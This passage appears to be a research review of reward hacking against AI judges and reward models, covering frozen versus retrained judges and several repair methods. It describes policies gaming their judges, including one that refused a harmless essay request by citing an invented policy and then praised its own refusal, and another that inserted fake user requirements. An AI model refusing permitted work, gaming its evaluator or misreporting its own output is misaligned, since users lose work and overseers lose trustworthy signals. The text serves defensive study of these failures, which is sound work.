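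Developers of newer preference judges have tried to correct both faults. Annotators rating aesthetic quality for *HPSv3++* (2026) were told to look for broken bodies, repeated background patterns and artifacts along edges. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a judge trained on people's votes on about 5 million pairs of images. Its developers randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images and added noise, which makes these surface features less useful for predicting votes. They still used a separate penalty for reward hacking when training the generator.

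### Adding a judge for distortions

Hong and colleagues built a separate judge for distortions using about 200 labelled images. The judge is a multimodal language model with 7 billion parameters, whose weights they left unchanged. An automatic procedure repeatedly examined the model's mistakes and rewrote its instructions. Under the final instructions, the model answers whether an image has faults such as irregular lighting, misplaced objects or blending errors, and the score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". On the 202 pairs, this judge scored the clean image higher in 161 cases and the distorted one in 39, an accuracy of 80 per cent. It is unclear from the paper whether the pairs included images used to write the instructions, so accuracy on new images may be lower.

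Adding the artifact judge to HPS raised the smaller generator's realism on WISE from 0.45 to 0.58. Adding Grounding DINO to HPS had raised it only to 0.48, so the gain depended on choosing a judge that could detect the missing quality. On the larger generator, the artifact judge raised realism under HPS from 0.47 to 0.66, above the untrained model's 0.55. It also improved realism with every other reward Hong and colleagues tried. The aesthetic rating under HPS fell, from 0.61 to 0.55 on the smaller generator, which they attribute to less exaggerated colour.

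AI models, not people, produced all of these benchmark ratings. The new judge is also frozen, and nobody has tested whether it stays reliable during much longer training. It still preferred the distorted image in almost a fifth of the test pairs. It is also instructed to disregard "intentional surreal elements", so with enough training against it, a generator might learn to make distortions look deliberate.

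## Does a better fixed judge hold up?

Most of the evidence for building a better fixed judge does not include a long training run, and nobody has tested Hong and colleagues' artifact judge in one either. Making a judge larger, having it reason before it scores, or training it on examples of its own mistakes usually improves its results on fixed test sets. Hundreds of training steps are a harder test because they give the policy time to find the judge's remaining flaws.

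### Larger judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested the effects of judge size and reasoning in a set-up modelled on Gao and colleagues' experiment. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers used these scores to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family. The judges that scored without reasoning had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. The researchers froze the judges and used GRPO to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against them for up to 1,200 steps. During training, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored each policy's responses to 1,000 new instructions.

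Most policies trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually earned its top score of 9. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell, and by the end every policy was severely hacking its judge, whatever the judge's size. With a larger judge, the gpt-oss-120b scores generally peaked higher and started falling later, much as Gao and colleagues had found with smaller reward models.

The researchers tried two ways of protecting the 14-billion-parameter judge. They added a KL penalty to the Llama policy's training at four strengths, and the policy hacked the judge at all four. They also had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each instruction, which the judge used both in its own training and while scoring the policies. The rubrics raised the judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but the policies still hacked the judge.

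*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied the effect of model size on school arithmetic, using a program that checked the final number as the gold standard. The judges were chat models without special training. They saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and replied yes or no without reasoning. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80 per cent of correct answers at the start. The table shows the results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, which solved 33 per cent of new problems before reinforcement learning.

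| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | New problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.9% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.5% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.1% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.0% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 43.0% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.8% | 89% | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge held up better. But the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 47, 76 and 89 per cent of wrong answers, so size is a poor guide when comparing judges from different developers. A better guide was how reliably a judge scored correct answers above wrong ones before training. Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, more reliable judges tended to accept fewer wrong answers later.

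That seems to conflict with Lyu and colleagues, who found that ranking less accurate judges as riskier was worse than guessing, but the two studies involved different flaws. Lyu and colleagues looked at empty answers, which are rare in an ordinary accuracy test. Wang's policies wrote fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes, which a developer skimming the outputs would not notice. In one example, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the solution gets each number right but gives the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted it. An accuracy test contains many mistakes of this kind, so it should better predict which judges will accept them.

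Wang also tested whether a judge is safe if it is far more capable than the policy. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy faced a judge six times its size, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy faced one about five times its size, yet the smaller policy began to fool its judge 2.6 times sooner. The judge's own ability therefore seems to matter more than its lead over the policy, although 12 combinations were too few to separate the two effects statistically. All these models were small, and Wang used only one kind of problem.

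### Judges that reason

The researchers who used gpt-oss-120b as a gold standard also trained judges to reason before scoring. They first trained these judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for matching its scores. After this training, reasoning made little difference on the fixed test set. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned scored 85.9 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, slightly below the 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason.

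The difference was large in policy training. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, all three policies earned almost the highest possible reward. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. A reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters did less well, and the policies trained against it eventually declined.

The steep rise came from a strategy for deceiving judges, which the researchers found throughout the roughly 100 responses they read from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge. One instruction asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The model refused, citing "platform policy", and printed a marker suggesting that its response had ended. Below the marker, it added a note that the response had "correctly refused the task". It then made up a policy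 prohibiting essays, personal development plans and text of any specified length, and repeated many times that the request violated it. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented policy as real, and it gave the response a 9.

The researchers had seen similar tricks in preliminary runs, so the judge's prompt already marked where each response began and ended, and told the judge to rate any response crafted to win a high score as very poor. They then rewrote the prompt to target the new strategy and added rules to the system message, which gpt-oss-120b was trained to prioritise. The judge still failed to detect the trick. This supports Wahi's doubts that rewriting a judge's instructions can make it reliable.

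The strategy also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. In Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6 per cent on creative writing, where the baseline was Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2 per cent and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4 per cent. On a set of difficult technical questions, the Llama policy scored only 39.1 per cent. The policies that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did not reach the same level, which the researchers attribute to differences between the starting models. They describe only the Llama policy's responses, so the other two may have got their high scores from gpt-oss-120b by using a similar strategy, by using a different one, or by giving better responses.

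A judge that compared responses in pairs led to an even more effective strategy. Each response was rewarded according to the share of the other responses in its group that it beat. After training against such a judge, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, the Llama policy scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on the technical questions, almost level with o3. Its responses restated the user's request and added requirements that the responses already met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these added requirements as the user's own, which put the competing response at a disadvantage.

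### What reasoning contributed

Reasoning alone did not produce the high scores. When the researchers used Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without training it on gpt-oss-120b's verdicts, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b improved only slightly. They also trained judges by reinforcement learning without first having them imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, this lowered agreement only from 89.3 to 86.0, but the policies went back to ordinary hacking, which gpt-oss-120b could detect.

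The length of the reasoning mattered too. Judges that had learned to write about 43 tokens before each score led to worse hacking than judges that wrote about 200. On average, gpt-oss-120b gave higher scores to policies trained against a judge that wrote about 980 tokens than to policies trained against either of these.

The study concludes that a judge needs access to the gold standard's reasoning, and enough reasoning of its own, to be effective. Given what the Llama policy wrote, it is at least as likely that a judge that has learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b shares its flaws, so training against that judge leads the policy to tricks that work on both. Judges without this training have different flaws, and tricks that exploit those do not earn high scores from gpt-oss-120b. People did not rate the policies' outputs, so the experiment cannot show how much the reasoning judges improved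 real quality, if at all.

### When the gold standard is also a model

From the scores alone, the researchers would have concluded that reasoning judges prevent reward hacking. In an experiment like Gao and colleagues', researchers detect hacking when the proxy reward and the gold-standard score move apart. The two stay together if the policy really improves, but also if it exploits a flaw that both judges share.

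A stronger model is therefore more useful as a gold standard when its score falls than when it rises. A fall still means something has gone wrong, because a shared flaw would have kept the score up. So shared flaws don't undermine the finding that larger judges only delayed hacking, or the collapse that Huang and colleagues measured with GPT-4o. A rise is much weaker evidence, especially if the training judge learned from the gold standard, as it did both here and in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

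A second model offers some protection, but GPT-4.1 did not catch the trick either. A judge from another developer might have caught it, since GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, but the evasions in Wong and colleagues' coding runs also worked on judges from other developers. Reading roughly 100 responses, which takes a person an afternoon, did expose the trick.

### Training a judge on truncated answers

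Zhao and colleagues made a more targeted repair by training a judge, Master-RM, on its ordinary examples plus truncated answers labelled as wrong. A typical truncated answer ends after a statement that solving the problem requires finding the mode, median and average. Another team had already trained a judge from the same starting model on the ordinary examples alone, so comparing the two judges isolates the effect of the truncated answers. The table gives the false-positive rates for the ten empty answers described earlier and agreement with people on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa.

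| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no judge training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary examples only | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM, 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
| Master-RM, 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |

Most of the drop in the average came from ordinary training. The truncated answers mattered more for the worst cases. On open-domain reasoning questions, for example, they cut the acceptance rate for a blank space from 11.5 to 0.1 per cent. The repair barely reduced agreement with people. The larger version of Master-RM was slightly easier to fool than the smaller one.

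Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts about two thirds of empty answers, labeled the ordinary examples. The smaller judges did not learn this flaw, presumably because the examples contained few empty answers for it to mislabel. A judge may therefore learn a flaw from the model that labels its training examples only if those examples include the mistakes the flaw causes.

These results all come from fixed tests. Zhao and colleagues report no training run against Master-RM, although repeating the collapsed run that started their project would have been an obvious test. They searched about 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to the known tricks, but report trying the new phrases only on GPT-4o. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." as an answer to half of the school arithmetic problems. It is unknown whether Master-RM would resist these phrases or anything a policy would find by itself.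 When Lyu and colleagues blocked a pattern that a policy was exploiting, the policy soon switched to another.

The closest thing to the missing test is AdvJudge-Zero, an earlier study that Wang summarises. AdvJudge-Zero searched for short strings that reverse a judge's verdict and hardened a judge against them. The hardened judge no longer showed spikes in false positives during GRPO training on mathematics. This is encouraging for defending against short strings, but Wang's policies fooled their judges with full solutions.

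Repairs can also fit the cases used to tune them too closely. Wahi tuned a judge's instructions on a subset of 15 cases until the judge matched human labels 80 per cent of the time. With the same instructions, the judge matched human labels only 51.9 per cent of the time on the full set of 54 code repositories.

### Finding a judge's mistakes automatically

Zhao and colleagues knew in advance which kind of flaw to repair. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, present a method called REFORM, which uses a reward model to find its own unknown mistakes. The difficulty is that someone has to know the right label for each new example. REFORM gets the label from the way it generates the text:

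1. A model that usually writes good responses produces one token at a time. At each step, REFORM considers the five likeliest next tokens and picks one that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text readable. The result should be a good response with an unfairly low score.
2. A second model, trained on reversed preferences so that it writes bad responses, goes through the same process with the aim of raising the score.
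3. REFORM keeps a new response only if the reward model ranks it wrongly against the other response in the original pair.
4. The developers add these examples to the original data with the correct ranking and train a new reward model from scratch.

Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to the 5 per cent of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently. In one mistake they found, a harmful answer full of misspellings scored 6.0, while the response marked as better in the data scored 3.4.

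They then tested the repaired models on responses with padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. On average, these changes affected the repaired models less than the originals, though capital letters were a slight exception. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on one data set and from 68.8 to 67.0 per cent on the other. The models had to be retrained from scratch, because when they simply continued training the existing model on the new examples, its accuracy on the second data set fell to 51.5 per cent, and guessing would score 50.

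Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Pathmanathan and Huang used their repaired judge to improve policies, and the results were as good as with the original judge or slightly better. But they applied only mild pressure, using best-of-16, which moves the outputs at most 1.8 nats from the starting model, and PPO with early stopping. They also trained a policy on the reward model's rankings of response pairs. These tests show that the repair did no harm, but none pushed the repaired judge until it failed, so they don't show whether it would hold up in a long training run. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that it would resist every kind of change, since no search could generate all possible failures.

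### A repaired judge under new training pressure

In a harder test, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to train an attacker policy to write responses that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. Human raters confirmed that between 79 and 100 per cent of the attacks succeeded against three leading reward models. Each had a different weakness: the 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model failed to penalise gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340-billion model rewarded missing punctuation.

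To repair a smaller reward model, they added about 1,000 successful attacks to its training data, each paired with a better response, and retrained it from scratch. Then they attacked the new version. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, as supporters of fixed judges would expect. But the result holds only for this method of attack, which misses any flaw that both reward models share. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the trained policies worse.

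Bukharin and colleagues then trained new policies against the repaired judge. With real preference data, policies trained against an ordinary reward model peaked after about 80 steps, while those trained against the repaired judge kept improving for two to three times as many. In a synthetic version, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard, there was little reward hacking. The best quality reached hardly changed, so the repair mainly postponed the decline. The repaired judge scored 84.0 on the RewardBench benchmark and the ordinary one 83.3, so a fixed test would not have revealed this benefit. The whole process took three times as much computing as ordinary training. AI models rated all the policies, so any trick that also fooled those models would have gone unnoticed.

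*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit. Policies trained against repaired reward models performed better than those trained against the unrepaired one and tended to stay closer to their starting point. A stronger version of the repair brought no significant further improvement. Staying closer to the starting point is consistent with having found fewer tricks, but it is only indirect evidence of that.

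### Outlasting the training run

Supporters of fixed judges can accept most of this and reply that a judge only has to stay reliable until training ends. Developers can look for the worst flaws beforehand and stop early if quality starts to fall. On this view, a better judge needs only to delay hacking, which both larger and repaired judges do. Bukharin and colleagues call the time until hacking begins the only known reliable measure of a reward model's robustness.

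The delay needed depends on the length of the run. Tripling a reliable period of 80 steps gives 240, but *Olmo 3* reports extending one run to 2,300. Steps in different experiments are not directly comparable, but a repair that only postpones hacking has to postpone it for longer as runs get longer.

Early stopping also requires a measure that falls when quality falls. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a developer could have used scores from gpt-oss-120b to decide when to stop training against a judge that did not reason. With a reasoning judge, those scores rose while the policy learned to refuse harmless requests, so a developer relying on them would have continued. The sudden rise after 700 to 1,000 steps was the best warning available. A sudden jump in score also exposed the problem with Su's policy, so a steep improvement is a good reason to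 stop and read the outputs.

An exact check can still mislead developers who apply it to the wrong outputs. In 11 of Wang's 12 combinations, the share of correct answers during training rose at first, in one case from 23 to 47 per cent. But when Wang took each policy's most likely answer to new problems, no combination gained more than 4 percentage points. In the four cases Wang checked, most of the early rise came from the policy's random samples becoming more like the answer it was already most likely to give. When Wang used the exact check as the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 points on new problems, so the judges caused at least part of that policy's weak results.

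Audits before training have had mixed results. Lyu and colleagues' exposure score worked well, but only on patterns they had planted. Wang chose in advance a method for predicting how badly a judge would fail, then tested it on three new judges. It ranked two of the three pairs correctly, while a simpler measure, how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones, ranked all three correctly. This is weak evidence, because a random ranking of three judges would be fully correct one time in six.

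Strategies that the policy does not yet use are harder for an audit to catch. The Llama policy's scores rose sharply only after at least 700 steps, when it had already written more than 700,000 responses. A few thousand responses sampled before training would probably not have included a refusal that cited an invented policy and came with a favourable review of itself. An audit can reject judges that would fail early, and requiring the judge to work out its own answer first might block some later tricks on tasks where answers can be compared. For open-ended writing, a developer who keeps the judge fixed still has to read outputs throughout the run.

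## Does retraining the judge during training help?

Repairing the judge before training mostly postponed exploitation, so some developers keep correcting it while the policy trains. Researchers tried this before language models had judges, in experiments where policies learned to play Atari games from choices between short clips of play. The policies never saw the game's score, which served as an exact gold standard.

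### Frozen and updated judges in Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues fitted a reward model to comparisons between clips one to two seconds long. The reward model normally received new comparisons throughout training, but in one variant the researchers gathered them all at the start, so it learned nothing from the policy's later play. In these tests, a program labelled the clips by looking up the true score, so the labels were correct.

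Policies trained on the early comparisons did poorly. In Pong, a simple tennis game, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training. But the early comparisons came from an untrained policy that played more or less at random, so the reward model was trained on almost no competent play. It may have failed for that reason rather than because it went out of date.

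Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, made a fairer comparison across nine games. For each game, they froze the finished reward model from the most successful run and trained a new policy against it from scratch. Each of these reward models had learned from 6,800 comparisons spread over its whole run. The new policy did not do significantly better in any game than policies whose reward model had learned alongside them, even though a finished reward model should make the game easier to learn.

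In three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new policy did much worse. The reward from the frozen model kept rising while the game score fell sharply. When the reward model kept learning, the researchers sometimes saw the same reward hacking, especially with noisy labels, but it was temporary.

The frozen reward model had been trained on all of the first policy's labelled mistakes. A new policy explores differently, so it probably reached situations the first one never did. If so, the protection came from labelling each policy's exploits as they appeared, not from the finished reward model.

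### Four rounds with a small language model

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied retraining the judge in experiments with language models, using simulated labels as Gao and colleagues did. Each round had four steps.

1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better response in each pair.
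3. The researchers trained a new judge from the same starting weights, using only the newest pairs, all the pairs so far, or a sample drawn from every round.
4. They trained a policy against that judge for 6,000 steps of PPO, with a very small KL penalty.

The policy had 410 million parameters and the judges 70 or 160 million. The researchers ran four rounds of each design and repeated each design eight times with different random seeds, except for one that they repeated four times. They measured quality with the gold model on 2,000 instructions not used in training.

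In the first round, the gold score fell sharply below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance, however the researchers combined the data. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every design still showed some over-optimization in the fourth.

Pooling the pairs from all rounds worked best. A judge trained on only the newest 1,000 pairs had no more data than the first judge, yet policies trained against it did clearly better, so training on new outputs improved the judge more than training on an equal number of old ones. Sampling the same number of pairs from across all rounds worked only slightly better than using the newest, so most of the extra benefit of pooling probably came from having up to four times as many labels. Averaging the judges from earlier rounds worked less well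 than pooling their data, at least with the smaller judges.

The policy's starting point also mattered. Restarting each round from the original model, as it was before any reinforcement learning, was the most reliable choice. A policy carried over from the previous round over-optimized again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the judge had new data. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's outputs had become less varied. GRPO would have the same problem, because it learns only from differences between the outputs in a group.

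A compromise was to start each round from weights partway between the previous round's initial and final weights. Average results improved steadily, but the runs that had over-optimized most did not recover. Restarting also discards whatever the policy had properly learned. A developer who plans to retrain the judge should keep early copies of the policy, because training with a better judge may not undo what the policy learned from the earlier one.

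These models are very small by current standards, and four rounds are too few to show whether the remaining over-optimization would eventually disappear. The same gold model labelled the training pairs and measured the result, so the experiment could not detect any flaw the judges learned from the gold model.

### Updating at every step

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, retrained the judge far more often, on mathematics problems with known answers. Their judge had 1.5 billion parameters and saw the reference answer. Each training step had two stages. First, the judge scored 16 responses per problem and GRPO updated the policy. Then the judge itself learned from one pair of responses per problem:

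- The correct response was one of the policy's own, chosen at random from those that a rule-based checker accepted.
- The wrong response was a rewritten version of the correct one. A language model changed the reasoning so that it ended in a wrong answer, and the checker confirmed that the answer was wrong.

The update widened the gap between the judge's scores for the two. The table compares this method, called Cooper, with training on the rule-based checker alone and with training on the same judge without updates. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the averages cover five benchmarks.

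| Reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5 1.5B, average | Llama 3.2 1B, MATH500 | Llama 3.2 1B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.63% | 54.57% | 29.58% | 38.50% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.55% | 57.48% | 34.20% | 42.19% |
| Frozen judge | 29.70% | 29.17% | 20.70% | 24.80% |
| Updated judge | 58.05% | 58.02% | 34.88% | 42.69% |

Two of the paper's printed averages for Qwen, 54.93 before training and 38.91 with the frozen judge, do not match the five scores behind them, so the table gives means recalculated from those scores.

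The frozen judge failed suddenly near step 120, when its reward jumped to almost 1.0 and the Qwen policy's accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 58 per cent to below 52. Final accuracy was 29.70 per cent, so the decline apparently continued. With the updated judge, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

The updated judge had two advantages over the frozen one. It changed as the policy changed, and it received new, reliable information about which answers were right. The checker accepts only 63 per cent of correct answers, but 96 per cent of the answers it accepts are correct. Training directly on the checker also avoided the collapse and came within about half a percentage point of Cooper on both averages. Researchers could separate the two advantages by giving a judge the same number of checked pairs before training and then freezing it.

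Hong, Yan and colleagues attribute the result to the updated judge closing loopholes as the policy finds them. But the judge is never trained on a response that exploited it. Every wrong example is an altered correct solution, so if a policy began to submit gibberish, the judge would not be trained to mark it wrong. It would only get more training in telling right answers from wrong ones in ordinary solutions. That training seems to have been enough here, although the judge's accuracy on a fixed test set rose only from 89.4 to about 89.7 per cent.

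The method also depends on the policy continuing to give some correct answers. If the checker accepts none of the 16 responses to a problem, Hong, Yan and colleagues skip the judge's update for that problem. If the policy switched entirely to a trick, the judge would therefore stop learning when updates were most needed.

### Revising the scoring system

For writing and role-play, which have no exact checker, Li and colleagues left the judge's weights unchanged and let their AI agent revise the criteria and the rest of the scoring system around it. The policy had 4 billion parameters and the judge 27 billion. Three other language models rated the finished policies, and a separate audit counted how often outputs showed known reward-hacking patterns. Li and colleagues did not tell the agent which patterns the audit counted.

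| Scoring system | Writing quality | Writing, hacking rate | Role-play quality | Role-play, hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| One fixed rubric | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| A fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| Criteria added during training | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| Criteria drawn from comparing outputs | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% |
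| Whole system revised (EvoRS) | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

The two methods that updated only the criteria ended with higher hacking rates than the untrained policy, and in role-play their rates also exceeded that of a single fixed rubric. EvoRS was the only method that lowered the hacking rate. It beat the best alternative in writing quality by only about half a point, but in role-play it was the only method that improved quality. With a larger policy of 8 billion parameters, the role-play gain shrank from 4.8 points to 1.8.

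Li and colleagues also ran a test much like Ibarz and colleagues' Atari test. They took the final scoring system from an EvoRS run and used it, unchanged, from the start of a new run. Role-play quality came to 60.6, about the same as before training and 5.1 points below the full method. The frozen scoring system therefore gave little benefit, even though it included all the corrections from the earlier run. The quality score does not show whether the new policy exploited the system or whether a system adjusted to late outputs gave an untrained policy poor guidance.

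Accepting revisions less selectively also lowered role-play quality. It fell by 3.2 points when the researchers removed the choice between candidate revisions, and by 1.8 points when they removed the option of rejecting them all.

Unlike Cooper, EvoRS had no exact checks to learn from. This makes its findings more relevant to open-ended tasks but harder to trust, since AI models proposed the corrections and rated the results. The audit counted only patterns the researchers had defined beforehand, so it could have missed new ones.

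### Image judges that learn alongside the generator

Image developers can easily get correct labels because they know which pictures are real. In adversarial training, a judge called a discriminator learns to tell real or reference pictures from generated ones, while the generator learns to raise the judge's score. If the generator starts to cover its images in stripes, the discriminator can learn that stripes indicate a generated image, and the stripes should stop earning reward.

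*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) compares this approach with Flow-GRPO, which trains against frozen rewards. Both methods reached similar benchmark scores, but in side-by-side comparisons the adversarially trained generator won 70 per cent of the time on image quality when PickScore supplied the reward, and 85.3 per cent on aesthetics when the reward came from reading text in the image. Some bias remained despite the updating, as training on PickScore still tended to lower image quality and training on the text-reading reward slightly harmed aesthetics.

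*CoRe* (2026) applies a related method to video. It updates the judge 5 to 10 times for every update of the generator, which is practical because only a small part of the judge changes. The gap between the judge's average scores for generated and real videos grew during training when the judge was fixed, but stayed near zero when the judge was updated.

A gap near zero could mean that generated videos have become as good as real ones, or that the judge cannot tell the difference. The researchers acknowledge that a generated video can match a real one's score without matching its quality, especially if the judge is weak. They add other terms to stabilise training, including one that keeps the generator close to the real videos it learned from.

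Real pictures also give a judge only part of the information it needs. A discriminator that checks only for realism would accept a convincing photograph of a dog when the request was for a cat. *CoRe* partly addresses this by also training its judge on people's preferences between pairs of real videos.

### When retraining teaches the judge to approve a trick

Retraining can make a judge worse if its new labels are wrong. Suppose 600 of a policy's 1,000 latest outputs use a trick and are all wrong, and half of the other 400 are right. The labeller makes no mistakes on the ordinary outputs, so it approves 50 per cent of them, but it approves 70 per cent of the outputs that use the trick. A judge trained on these labels would learn that the trick is a sign of quality. If the labeller approved only 30 per cent of the outputs with the trick, the judge would learn that it is a sign of poor quality.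 The labeller can therefore make many mistakes and still be useful, provided it approves outputs with the trick less often than ordinary ones.

The Llama policy that cited invented rules to refuse harmless requests would not meet this condition. The stronger model that had labelled the judge's training data, gpt-oss-120b, gave these refusals nearly full marks, so retraining the judge on new labels from it would probably have reinforced the trick. Wang and colleagues warn about this kind of shared blind spot.

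*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) studied wrong training signals in four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks. In one grid world, the policy should push a box upwards, but pressing a certain cell gives a false bonus. A policy that only maximises the reward keeps collecting the bonus and moves the box down. The researchers first trained a reward model on data without such exploits, then placed the policy in the flawed version.

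In one comparison, Opryshko and colleagues froze this reward model while the policy continued to train. The policy did as well as one trained on the true goal in five of the seven tasks. They froze the model because they expected that further training on the observed rewards would teach it to predict the false bonus and pass it on to the policy. They did not measure this, but ordinary policies in the same study, which trained directly on the observed rewards, did learn to exploit them. This suggests that a frozen judge can be safer than one that keeps training when the reward signal is contaminated.

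Freezing the reward model is not always safe, however. In a grid world called Absent Supervisor, the quickest route crosses a forbidden cell. A supervisor who punishes crossing it was always present in the clean data, but only half the time afterwards. With the frozen reward model, nine of ten runs ended with lower scores than the worst run trained on the true goal.

Opryshko and colleagues' own method lets the reward model keep learning but screens what it learns from. When an observed reward differs from the reward model's prediction, the method trains two temporary copies of the policy, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies with the current reward model and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In all seven tasks, the resulting policies performed nearly as well as those trained on the true goal. When the researchers instead discarded every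 surprising reward in the box-pushing task, the policy missed legitimate improvements.

The screening made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. It also needs clean initial data and cannot reject a trick that the reward model already rewards. The second limitation makes it less useful for language-model judges, whose flaws are usually present before training starts. EvoRS tests its revisions before adopting them for much the same reason, and it would also have difficulty with a flaw that its AI agent does not recognise.

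People can supply misleading labels too. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on human labels played Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong clearly worse than policies trained on labels based on the game score. The labellers tried to guide the policy by favouring clips in which it seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. As a result, the policy sometimes got stuck repeating the same promising move, because it could earn reward each time.

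### Cost, timing and forgetting

How often developers can retrain a judge depends largely on where the new labels come from.

| Study | When the judge changed | Source of new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues | Throughout training, less often later | The game's score, or people |
| Wolf and colleagues | Every 6,000 steps | A larger reward model |
| Hong, Yan and colleagues | Every step | A rule-based checker |
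| Li and colleagues | Every 5 steps, if a revision passed its test | An AI agent |
| *CoRe* | 5 to 10 times per generator step | Real videos |

Human labels were affordable for Atari games, where Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Each comparison took only three to five seconds. If comparing two written answers takes two minutes, a person would need about 33 hours to label the 1,000 pairs in one of Wolf and colleagues' rounds. Cooper's 10 passes over 10,000 problems could require up to 100,000 pairs, or more than 3,300 hours. Updating the judge at every step is therefore practical only with automatic labels, and for most open-ended writing those come only from other AI models.

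Human feedback could still work if developers spread a modest number of labels over a run. Christiano and colleagues asked for labels at a rate that fell in proportion to the time elapsed, so the reward model learned quickly at first but still saw some of the later play. This schedule suits a policy that changes mostly early on, but it is less suitable when a trick appears late, as it did after 700 steps or more with the Llama policy.

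The studies in the table differ in too many ways to show which retraining interval works best. In Lyu and colleagues' blocking experiments, the policy switched to a second trick within 10 or 20 steps of when it had found the first, which gives a rough idea of how fast a judge may need to respond. Retraining the judge every few thousand steps would leave plenty of time for a trick to take over, and Wolf and colleagues found that a policy may not recover afterwards.

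Updating the judge more often helps only if the newly labelled outputs include the trick. If a trick appears in 1 per cent of outputs, a random sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no examples of it. If it appears in 5 per cent, that chance falls below 1 per cent. Small samples therefore tend to include a trick only once it has begun to spread. Choosing which outputs to label can help in principle, but Ibarz and colleagues found that selecting clips on which several reward models disagreed worked no better than choosing at random.

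A judge trained only on recent outputs may also forget old flaws. Once a policy stops using a trick, new data contains no examples of it, and the judge may start accepting it again. The Atari experiments kept every comparison, which should guard against this. Cooper trains its judge only on the current batch, and EvoRS tests revisions on recent outputs, so neither directly checks whether an old trick has started working again. Training only on new examples can also damage a judge more broadly, as Pathmanathan and Huang found when they did not retrain theirs from scratch.

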